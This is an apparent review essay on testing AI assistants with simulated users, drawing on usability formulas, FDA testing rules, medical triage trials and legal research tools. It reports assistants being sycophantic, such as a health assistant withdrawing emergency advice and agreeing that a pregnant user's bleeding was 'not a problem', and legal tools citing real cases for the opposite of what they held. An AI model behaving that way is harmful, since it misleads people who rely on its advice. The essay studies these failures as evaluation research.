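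Whether such cases are common is partly a question about averages, and usability researchers have argued over it for decades. Nielsen and Landauer's formula for the number of problems that $n$ users or evaluators find has the same shape:

$$\text{Found}(n) = N\left(1 - (1 - \lambda)^n\right)$$

$N$ is the total number of problems, and $\lambda$, which corresponds to $er$, is the chance that one session reveals an average problem. Across their studies, $\lambda$ averaged 0.31. Nielsen (2000) used this figure in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* to derive the well-known estimate that five users find about 85% of the problems.

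The average can be 0.31 even if some problems never appear. Suppose half of a product's problems show up in 62% of sessions and the other half in none. The formula still predicts that five users will find about 85% of the problems, but they will find just under 50%, and adding more users will never raise that above half. Something similar may have happened in Nielsen and Landauer's own study. For the banking system, the curve fitted to the untrained evaluators levels off at 12 problems, while the curves for both groups of specialists level off at 16. The model tends to underestimate totals a little, so the untrained evaluators might have found the remaining four eventually.

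Critics of the formula have focused on these differences. In *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, Woolrych and Cockton object that it makes unwarranted assumptions about how individuals differ in the problems they reveal. SIGCHI Bulletin's *How Many Users Does it Take to Change a Web Site?* (2001) describes a study by Jared Spool and colleagues in which 18 users found fewer than half of a website's predicted problems. Nielsen had limited the formula to comparable users and recommended testing at least three people from each distinct group. That is sensible for problems that a third of users run into, but testing three members of the group in the example above would reveal that group's failure only 14% of the time.

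Simulated sessions fit the assumption of independence less well than human ones do, because a thousand runs of one simulator resemble a thousand sessions with the same person. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Rerunning one model does not capture this variation. If a given simulator has probability $q$ of being able to trigger the failure, the chance of finding it becomes $q\left(1 - (1 - er)^n\right)$, which never exceeds $q$. Using several different simulators helps, provided they do not all miss the same failures.

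Running more simulated conversations also produces more false alarms. The 600 in the table would contain about three real failures. A judge that caught all three but wrongly flagged 2% of the sound conversations would add about twelve false alarms. In a specialist field, an expert would have to separate the real failures from the false alarms.

### Making tests with people a condition of release

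The argument so far is about where a tester should spend money, and it would still allow a company to release an assistant that no real user has tried. Bean and colleagues go further. They recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators make systematic testing with human users a step before any public deployment in healthcare, partly because the simulated patients in their trial predicted poorly or not at all how real participants would do.

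The 2016 guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, on testing whether people can use a device safely shows what such a rule can look like. Representative users carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause harm, usually in a mock-up of the real setting. Observers record errors and "close calls", in which the user makes a dangerous mistake but recovers in time. Testers then interview the participants, because users often know things that observers cannot see. In one hypothetical example, three participants begin to flush an infusion line still connected to the patient. Two others make no mistake but tell the interviewer that the screen for that step confused them.

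The guidance sets 15 participants as a practical minimum. It bases this on an experiment by Faulkner (2003) rather than on the discovery formula, whose assumptions it rejects as unrealistic. In the experiment, random groups of five users found 86% of known problems on average, but the worst group found only 55%. Every group of 15 found at least 90%.

A rule puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. If serious errors persist, the manufacturer has to show that it cannot practically reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the risk. Promising to fix the design in the next version is not enough. A similar rule for assistants would mean that good results with simulated users could never justify a release by themselves. However, the FDA's guidance is formally nonbinding, and its recommendations depend on risk. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that under later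 guidance, the need to submit test data depends on factors such as the complexity of the interface and existing safeguards.

This model fits assistants imperfectly. A device maker can list the intended users and the dangerous tasks, but people use a general-purpose assistant for almost anything, so the rule suits products with a stated purpose, such as medical advice. Updates are also harder to test. The FDA lets a manufacturer retest only the parts of a device that a change affects, but a new language model can change any reply, so a company would have to repeat the whole study or use simulated conversations to decide which parts to repeat.

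A rule that set only the number of participants would also do little for niche populations. Fifteen general users would have a 1.5% chance of finding the failure in the example. Even for the general population, 15 sessions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The rule would have to specify which groups take part and who reviews the results.

Some failures will escape any test before release. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues for field tests where people will use a system, because changes in how they behave or work take time to appear. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), on chatbots and mental illness, predicts that real conversations will be far more varied than simulation or in-house testing can cover, and calls for companies to monitor risks after release. Hour-long scripted sessions with hired participants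 don't match that variety either.

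## Whether simulated users behave like real ones

Researchers measure how differently simulated and real users behave either by giving people and models the same task or by having a model write the next message in a conversation a real person began.

### The same 165 tasks for people and models

Zhou and colleagues had 31 models play the same τ-bench customers as their 451 participants. Eighteen of the models were commercial, nine had open weights, and four were trained to imitate users or talk like people. GPT-5.2 was the assistant in every conversation. Three groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, so the team could also compare people with other people. The comparison covers four dimensions of behavior.

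Communication style includes features such as message length and politeness. Of the participants' messages, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Only 15.3% contained a polite word such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's.

Information pattern is how much detail users give and how early they give it. A typical customer might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated one immediately gives a full name, email address, order number and order date.

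Clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a luggage set for the same set in red. The human participant asked whether that was possible, then gave a name and ZIP code. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, asked whether it was cursed with bad luck and wrote that it was crossing its fingers about an email address. It expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, did so in 3.0%, so simulators can express uncertainty too often or too rarely.

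Error reaction is how users respond when something goes wrong. In one airline task, the conversation had turned to the wrong reservation. The human participant refused to confirm the change and repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologized, asked for help finding the right trip, and told the assistant to add three bags to a reservation that the assistant had just pointed out was for a different trip.

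To turn such differences into scores, Zhou and colleagues take the simulator's value $M$ and the human value $H$ on each measure and compute their overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 47.6. Equal values score 100. The score ignores the direction of a difference, so a simulator that is twice as polite as people gets 66.7, and so does a simulator that is half as polite. It also compares averages, so a simulator that is always mildly polite can match a population of many curt customers and a few effusive ones.

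The User-Sim Index is the average of six numbers. Four are the dimension scores, each the mean overlap over several measures. The fifth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's. The sixth is 100 minus the calibration error, which is the average gap in percentage points between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real users, over tasks grouped by difficulty. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100.

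About two fifths of that difference comes from communication style, on which DeepSeek scored 45.1 and people 87.4. DeepSeek came closer on error reactions, with 87.6 against 93.5, but this is the weakest of the measures. It counts emotional words, accusations and changes of plan in all of a user's messages, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake, so a simulator that complained at the wrong moments could still score well.

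More capable models were not reliably more realistic simulators. Among OpenAI's models, the index tended to rise with capability, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the small and older Claude 3 Haiku.

### A thousand conversations that people chose to have

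Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the intent-mismatch analysis, started from real conversations instead in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They selected 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-1M, two public collections of chatbot logs. In each, the user had spent at least four turns on a single task. The tasks span 16 domains, including cybersecurity, mental health, job applications and songwriting. A model summarized each user's goal in fewer than 20 words, without personal details, and simulated users pursued the same goals with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

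Their framework, realsim, compares the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions. Five are the kind of help users request, the feedback they give, the emotions they express, the personal information they disclose and the knowledge they seem to have. The other three are length, language (readability and vocabulary) and errors in grammar or spelling. For feedback and disclosure, the table shows how far each simulator's distribution is from that of real users, where 0 means no difference.

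| User | Words per conversation | Errors | Distance in feedback | Distance in disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.2 | – | – |
| UserLM-8B | 90 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 2.0 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 2.1 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 9.9 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with a tailored persona | 2,102 | 6.5 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

All the general-purpose models wrote far more than people did, gave more positive feedback and disclosed more about invented relatives, past activities and plans. A persona written for the scenario, such as an adult who has just learned they have type 2 diabetes, made GPT-5.2 even wordier and less reserved. GPT-5.2 and people had similar error figures, probably because the model's instructions mentioned that people make typos. These figures appear to be counts per conversation. If so, GPT-5.2 made about 1.5 errors per 100 words,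 compared with about 6 for real users.

UserLM-8B comes closest to real users overall, although its developers trained it on WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations. It ranked low in Zhou and colleagues' study, with an index of 62.0, which suggests that a model can sound like a chatbot user without being good at following detailed instructions to play an airline customer.

Many of the real users were talking to older assistants, so GPT-4o-mini may simply have earned more praise. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people planning trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill, and 1,856 from simulated users. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations and people in 25.1%. Most people gave no feedback, whether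 their assistant was a GPT model (76.5%) or another company's model (68.6%).

Wang and colleagues also found that simulated users wrote nearly five times as much per turn as people did and usually asked for a complete plan at the start, while people more often worked step by step. Although people wrote less, an automated grader rated their questions as more specific in three of the four scenarios. Both groups usually covered many aspects of a plan briefly before going into detail on some of them. The exception was the gift scenario, where more than half of the simulated users stopped at the overview, compared with 6% of people.

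The gap between simulated and real users also depends on the subject. In the job-application conversations, Liu and colleagues found that real users mostly asked the assistant to write or revise something, while GPT-4o-mini, simulating a user, kept asking how to improve a resume. Testing a resume assistant this way would reveal much more about its advice than about its writing. In one health conversation, the real user described a diabetic patient with a five-day cough, fever and abnormal sounds in the right lung. Given a one-line summary of that conversation, UserLM-8B invented a 13-year-old boy having a panic attack. This case fits the summary but tests entirely different medical knowledge.

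### The failures that each gap would hide

When users provide everything at the start, testers can't tell whether the assistant asks good questions. If a customer says only that the return is "under Sarah", the assistant has to find out which Sarah, which order and which item. An assistant that guesses, or asks for the wrong thing, will fail with this customer but may pass with one who opens with the order number. Similarly, if a simulated user mentions an allergy unprompted, the tester won't find out whether a recipe assistant would have asked.

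Newer models still reveal more of their task at the start than real users do. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that real users revealed 56% of their task in their first message, compared with 70% to 77% for models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Real users also used a median of 34 words for each part of the task, while the general-purpose models used between 77 and 190. Adjusting the style of the simulated messages may not be enough to change this. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of people solving a board-based task with an assistant, example messages made simulated participants sound much more like real ones, but the simulated participants still gave exact board coordinates more often than real participants did.

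A simulated user's politeness can hide how poorly an assistant recovers from mistakes. If a customer replies only "Wrong reservation", the assistant has to work out which reservation they mean, perhaps while they are losing patience. When GPT-4o plays the customer, it apologizes and makes an alternative request, so the conversation continues without the assistant having to work out what went wrong. An assistant that would have repeated its mistake to an annoyed customer may therefore look competent.

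Because simulated users constantly praise the assistant, tests that use them can also miss its failure to notice when a silent user is dissatisfied. Most of Wang and colleagues' participants never commented on the advice, so the assistant had to infer from their next request whether it had helped. Simulated users also promised to follow the advice in 95.6% of conversations, compared with 13.6% for people. When a simulated user promises to take a proposed trip, the test can't show whether the assistant would adapt to a person who can't afford it and would probably ask for a cheaper one.

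A test with simulated users who write tidily won't show whether an assistant misreads typos and fragments, such as a misspelled medicine name. When simulated users exaggerate their doubt, as GPT-4o did, their confusion is easy to spot, so an assistant that overlooks a single hesitant phrase may still do well.

In one recent study, a simulated user pushed back more often than real users did, which complicates the usual summary of these results, that simulated users are too cooperative. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real and simulated replies in WildChat conversations where the assistant had just challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Luna's reaction depended much more on whether the assistant was right.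 When the assistant endorsed a false belief, Luna objected 58% of the time and real users 12%.

In one of these conversations, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because an outside observer would have to wait forever to see it happen. The assistant agreed that the observer never sees the crossing. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. Corrections like this hide sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because a real person would have left the conversation more convinced of the false belief.

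Other simulators reacted to challenges more like people do, although not necessarily at the same rate. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges, about twice the human rate for the same conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 after 13.5%. Huang used language models to label both the pushback and whether the assistant's position was correct, so the exact rates are uncertain. But simulators differ enough that a tester should check the particular model rather than assume it is too agreeable.

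Together, these gaps may explain why the assistant in Zhou and colleagues' study completed more tasks with most general-purpose simulators (up to 77.8%) than with people (63.6%), but the experiment did not measure the effects of politeness, early disclosure and the other gaps separately. A lower success rate does not mean that a simulator is realistic, either. The assistant succeeded less often with all four specially trained models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions.

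### When the simulated user also gives the rating

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 answer the participants' survey about the same conversations. On a three-point scale ("no", "partially", "yes"), it rated the assistant an average of 1.11 points more human-like than the participants did, or 55% of the range. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the assistant again, and its overall score was higher by 18% of the range. A developer who relied on these ratings could fail to notice that people find an assistant robotic and would rather avoid it, even when it completes their tasks.

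GPT-5.1 was, however, slightly less likely than the participants to consider the task complete. The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues see this as a limitation of the check, but some of the disagreement may be the participants' error, because a customer cannot see whether the assistant changed the wrong record.

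Another model's judgment of whether a simulated user seems realistic can also be unreliable. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and a reference set of human dialogues 0.772. The judge's criteria favored long conversations with many follow-ups, and it counted the simulators' wordy cooperation as fluency, so it rewarded some of the habits that distinguish simulated users from people.

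### Paid participants are not natural users either

Crowd workers acting out a script are a questionable standard for natural behavior, and both Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues assigned their participants' tasks. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020) had already listed artificial tasks, scripts and the absence of prospective users among the common flaws of research on conversational systems. A worker who is paid for the session may type "Daiki Johnson 80273" to finish quickly, and a simulator is then scored lower for not imitating that haste. Zhou and colleagues also introduced a bias by keeping only conversations that showed reasonable effort, since some real customers are careless.

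Wang and colleagues' data contain a sign of this problem. Learning a skill was the only scenario in which people asked less specific questions than simulated users. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants found it hard to ask precise questions about an unfamiliar skill they had been told to learn. Someone who wanted to learn the skill might have had plenty of precise questions.

People are not automatically good at imitating other people, either. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked 12 people to read the start of WildChat conversations and write the user's next message. Their messages were no closer to the real ones in wording, meaning or style than those of nine language models. The people did better than the models at matching sentence structure and predicting when the user would stop. The models continued the conversation between 87% and 99% of the time.

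The objection weakens the role-play studies but does not explain the whole gap. The WildChat and LMSYS-1M users had their own reasons for using an assistant, and they too wrote less than simulated users, revealed less and gave less praise. Users in these logs are not a representative sample, and nobody can rerun their tasks with a different assistant. But role-play has different weaknesses, so agreement between the two sources on length, disclosure and praise is good evidence that these gaps are real. The evidence on reactions to errors is weaker, since it comes mainly from word counts in role-played conversations. Averages from either source do not show whether the gaps are wider for some groups, such as older people or speakers of a dialect.

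Role-play is least suited to studying how people lose interest, because participants never have to decide whether they want what is being offered. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, one model wrote the customer's next message, and another classified both the real and the simulated versions. In one example, the real customer, a parent, wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked about the price. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones.

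The simulated customers imitated eventual buyers fairly well and did not invent purchases. Most of the error came from people who were about to leave, and it was largest after a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated customers appeared to be considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Testing with these simulated customers would therefore hide the fault in an assistant that pushes too hard, and might even favor it over one that stops when it should. Chen studied a single service, where parents shop on behalf of their adult children and often refuse indirectly, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. If paid participants are also reluctant to walk away, comparing simulated customers with them will underestimate this part of the gap.

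## Whether simulated results predict real ones: medical advice to the public

Simulated patients who behave unlike people could still give useful results if the assistants that fail them also fail real patients. Bean and colleagues tested whether this happens by running the same medical experiment with members of the public and with simulated patients.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, including gallstones, pneumonia, hay fever and subarachnoid hemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. In one, a young man has a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother is constantly out of breath, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. Each scenario includes irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so readers have to work out what matters. The doctors revised the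 scenarios until they all agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined having the symptoms. Three groups each consulted a different assistant (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they considered relevant. The level of care counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. The conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the answer key, and wrong guesses did not lower the score.

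When the assistants received the whole scenario and answered the questions themselves, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who consulted them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

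### Where the right answer got lost

The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, which explains part of the drop in accuracy. The rest of the drop came afterwards, because participants' final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did.

The assistants suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The scoring may exaggerate the overall drop, because it favors long lists and participants wrote short ones. But the control group did better under the same scoring.

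Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each combination of assistant and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant asked about severe stomach pains without saying where they were or how often they came, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The assistant suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

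The assistants made mistakes too. In two conversations they started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In another, the assistant recommended that someone in Britain call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two participants with the brain hemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One described a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o said it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room. The other also described a stiff neck and trouble with light, but wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room.

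Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistent responses to very similar messages, but the messages differ in a way that matters to a doctor, because a sudden onset is a warning sign of a bleed. A doctor who received the first message would probably have asked how the headache began. GPT-4o did not ask, and the participant may not have known that this detail mattered.

### The same trial with simulated patients

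In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the patient. Its prompt, adapted from earlier medical research, described a patient with no medical knowledge who had to assess their symptoms using the scenario and an AI model's help. The prompt also required lay language, reasonably short messages and no invented symptoms. Ten runs for each combination of assistant and scenario produced 300 conversations.

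| Correct answers | Assistant alone | Real participants with an assistant | Simulated patients with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% | 57.3% |

Simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the drop in identifying conditions, but none of the drop in choosing the right level of care, which matters more for safety. A developer who relied on them would have missed that people make worse decisions with the assistant than the assistant makes alone. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

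Results that are always too high by the same amount would still be useful, because a tester could correct for the difference. Bean and colleagues therefore checked whether simulated patients at least struggled with the same scenarios as people. For each assistant, they fitted a straight line through the ten scenarios:

$$H = a + bS$$

$S$ is the percentage of simulated patients who get a scenario right, and $H$ is the predicted percentage for people. If the slope $b$ is 1 and simulated patients score ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people are predicted to score ten points higher on it too. If $b$ is 0, the prediction for people is the same whatever the simulated patients score. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

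| Assistant | Slope for conditions | Slope for level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

For the level of care, simulated patients scored 0% or 100% on nearly every scenario, so the slope mostly compares the scenarios they solved with those they failed. With GPT-4o, real people scored about 33 percentage points higher on the scenarios that simulated patients solved. Knowing the simulated result therefore helps a tester only a little.

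The simulation gave no useful information about how well real patients identify conditions. Suppose 90% of simulated patients using an assistant recognize gallstones but only 40% recognize pneumonia. With a slope of zero, the best guess for the share of real patients who would recognize each condition is the same, so the developer cannot tell which one to work on.

The trial does not establish whether assistants that score higher with simulated patients also do better with real people. Each line compares scenarios for a single assistant, and three assistants are too few to test a ranking, especially since people did similarly badly with all of them. If the slope were also zero across assistants, one that scored 90% with simulated patients would be no better a choice than one that scored 60%. But in Dou and colleagues' tutoring study, simulated and real users ranked nine assistants in nearly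 the same order, so whether simulated users can rank assistants correctly may depend on the task.

Each slope is also uncertain because there are only ten scenarios. The intervals for conditions all exclude a slope of 1, but the Command R+ interval reaches 0.5. The simulated scores are noisy too, with a standard error of up to 16 points for ten runs, and such noise flattens a fitted line. The trial therefore rules out close prediction but not a modest relationship.

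### Newer assistants

The models in the trial are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by The Star, said that the company had phased out the version in the trial and that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that the models were state of the art in late 2024 and that "The problem was interaction with people." More follow-up questions might ease that problem, but only a test with people can show by how much.

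Newer models appear to be better at choosing a level of care by themselves. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level of care in 77.3% of its answers to respiratory questions. No patients took part, and the cases differ from those in the Oxford study, so the result is only roughly comparable with Oxford's 56.3%.

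Newer models still do not reliably ask questions before giving advice. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three of them with four scripted patients, whose opening messages were short and vague. One patient is throwing up and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal diabetes, a skipped insulin dose and abnormal breathing, which together suggest a life-threatening complication. In that case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

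A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to 0 of 12. Even with the instruction, only one model asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. The models did better when a message sounded alarming. When the patient wrote only "chest hurt", all three asked questions without the instruction. They also corrected most of the unsafe plans patients mentioned, such as sleeping it off. Each conversation ran only once, and a script cannot show how many real patients would stop reading before they reached the questions.

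### Better simulated patients

The Oxford team used one model and one short prompt to simulate patients, so a better simulator might have predicted real results better. But patients simulated in other ways have also varied too little. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real questionnaire respondents who had the same total score. Across 17 models, the real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the simulated patients. Giving the models real patients' symptom profiles narrowed this gap.

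Other researchers make simulated patients worse at explaining themselves. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) instructs them to be vague about the location, onset and duration of symptoms, and clinicians found these patients more realistic than those in the earlier simulator it builds on. *VeriSim* (2026) adds noise to patients' communication, which lowered the diagnostic accuracy of three medical models by 16 to 22 percentage points (from 78.4% to 62.8% for Meditron-70B). Changes like these could bring average scores closer to scores with real patients. But to be useful for prediction, a simulator also has to fail in the same cases as people, and adding the same noise everywhere does not ensure that.

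The usual checks on simulators do not measure whether simulated results predict real ones. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians judged whether the simulated patients in 32 conversations were plausible and consistent with real medical records. *TeleMedBench* (2026) checks whether simulated patients contradict their case record and complete their planned tasks. The simulated patients in the Oxford study might well have passed a consistency test, since their prompt forbade them to invent symptoms. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with human actors, partly because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain.

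A simulator can still find dangerous failures without predicting how common they are. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health assistants that serve people in Kenya, South Africa and India through WhatsApp. Local experts checked the simulated users against samples of real conversations and revised them until they seemed representative. The assistants correctly recognized emergencies at first, but withdrew their advice when the simulated users played down their symptoms without adding new facts. One agreed with a simulated pregnant user that her vaginal bleeding was "not a problem".

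A developer should fix this fault whether it affects one real user in ten or one in a thousand. Finding it depended on people who knew the users, because the team had to write scenarios in which users played down their problems. The lead authors work for UserTrace, which gives them an interest in the method's success, but a clinician can easily verify the faults they describe.

### Patients with real symptoms

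Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network for evaluating AI in medicine, raised a different objection in The Star, that people may talk to an assistant differently about their own health than about a made-up case. Someone in pain does not have to search a page of text for the relevant symptom, but may be too frightened or tired to describe it well. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that these leave out stress and urgency. Real users also leave out information. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) found incomplete context and leading questions in a collection of 11,000 real health conversations.

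*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Google, tested an assistant on people with real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of an assistant built on Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, and their diagnoses were on average 27.6% more accurate. For 77.7% of the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, that diagnosis was among the assistant's five suggestions.

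That figure can be compared with the 66% to 73% of Oxford conversations in which the assistant mentioned a relevant condition, but not with the 34.5%, because Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list and not what users concluded from it. Their comparison of the five versions is stronger evidence, since it shows that an assistant can recover some of the missing information by asking for it.

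In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had their assistant, AMIE, interview 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one, but the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and patients had to have a computer and speak English as their main language.

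AMIE's results also offer some support for testing with simulated patients played by trained actors. In earlier studies with such actors, AMIE had matched or outperformed primary care doctors at diagnosis. In the clinic, blinded raters found no significant difference between its lists of possible diagnoses and the doctors', although they judged the doctors' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The earlier diagnostic result was therefore a fairly good guide to AMIE's performance with real patients. However, the doctors could read AMIE's transcript before the appointment, so their diagnoses were not independent of it.

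These studies suggest that less information is now lost between the user and the assistant when the assistant conducts a proper interview. They do not show whether people have become better at recognizing the right suggestion, the step where most of the Oxford loss occurred. A study listed on Syfrah, a clinical trials website, is better suited to that question. Participants each read one of 48 short health scenarios and record their own diagnosis and choice of care, then revise both after using either DeepSeek or a search engine.

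## Legal assistants: errors that lawyers and litigants bring to light

In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. A program can catch this kind of error by looking up each case in a database. Errors involving real cases are harder to find. Someone has to read the case to know whether it supports the claim, and even then may not realize that a more important case is missing.

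### When the case is real

One such error concerns Robers v. United States, a 2014 Supreme Court decision about how much someone who obtained a loan by fraud must repay the lender. The law subtracts the value of any part of the lost property that the lender has got back. Suppose a bank lends a fraudster $200,000 for a house, takes the house when it is worth $150,000, and sells it a year later for $120,000. The fraudster still owes $50,000 if the house counts as returned property, but $80,000 if only the money from the sale counts.

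Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, report that an AI research tool from Westlaw, a leading American legal database, stated the first view and cited Robers as the case that established it, although the Court held the opposite. The citation would still pass a quick check, because the case exists, its name is right, and it discusses both collateral and the phrase "any part". To notice the error, a person has to read what the Court decided.

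A real case can also mislead because it is no longer good law, or because it applies to a different court or stage of a lawsuit. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as current law and supported this by citing the decision that overturned the rule. It also presented a trial-court standard for awarding lawyers' fees as a rule for appeal courts.

Omissions leave no trace in the answer. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that a reader can find a missing authority only by redoing the research. One New York judge said a major problem in AI-generated filings was "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring decisions of the state's own appeal court. Omissions are a greater risk when a vendor promises completeness. LexisNexis advertises AI surveys of the law in all fifty states that take minutes instead of weeks, according to *Benchmarking Legal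 RAG* (2026). A lawyer would easily spot a missing state in such a survey, but not a missing provision. Omissions are easier to detect in a test, because lawyers can do the research first and list what a good answer must contain.

### Lawyers write the questions and grade the answers

Magesh and colleagues ran an expert-led study of three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practical guides from Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. All three use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The companies had advertised RAG as a cure for hallucinations, the false statements that language models tend to produce.

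The team prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not select questions that produced errors. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that differs between courts or has changed, 22 contained a mistaken premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. Forty of the 202 came unchanged from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course, and the team wrote or adapted the rest.

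Graders with legal expertise then judged whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether it was grounded, meaning that its sources support it. For example, if the question is whether the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, the answer "yes" is grounded if it cites Obergefell v. Hodges, the case that decided this. If it cites nothing, it is ungrounded and counts as incomplete. If it cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning, it is misgrounded. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. To check the grading, another person regraded 48 answers using only the written criteria and agreed with the first verdict on 85.4% of them.

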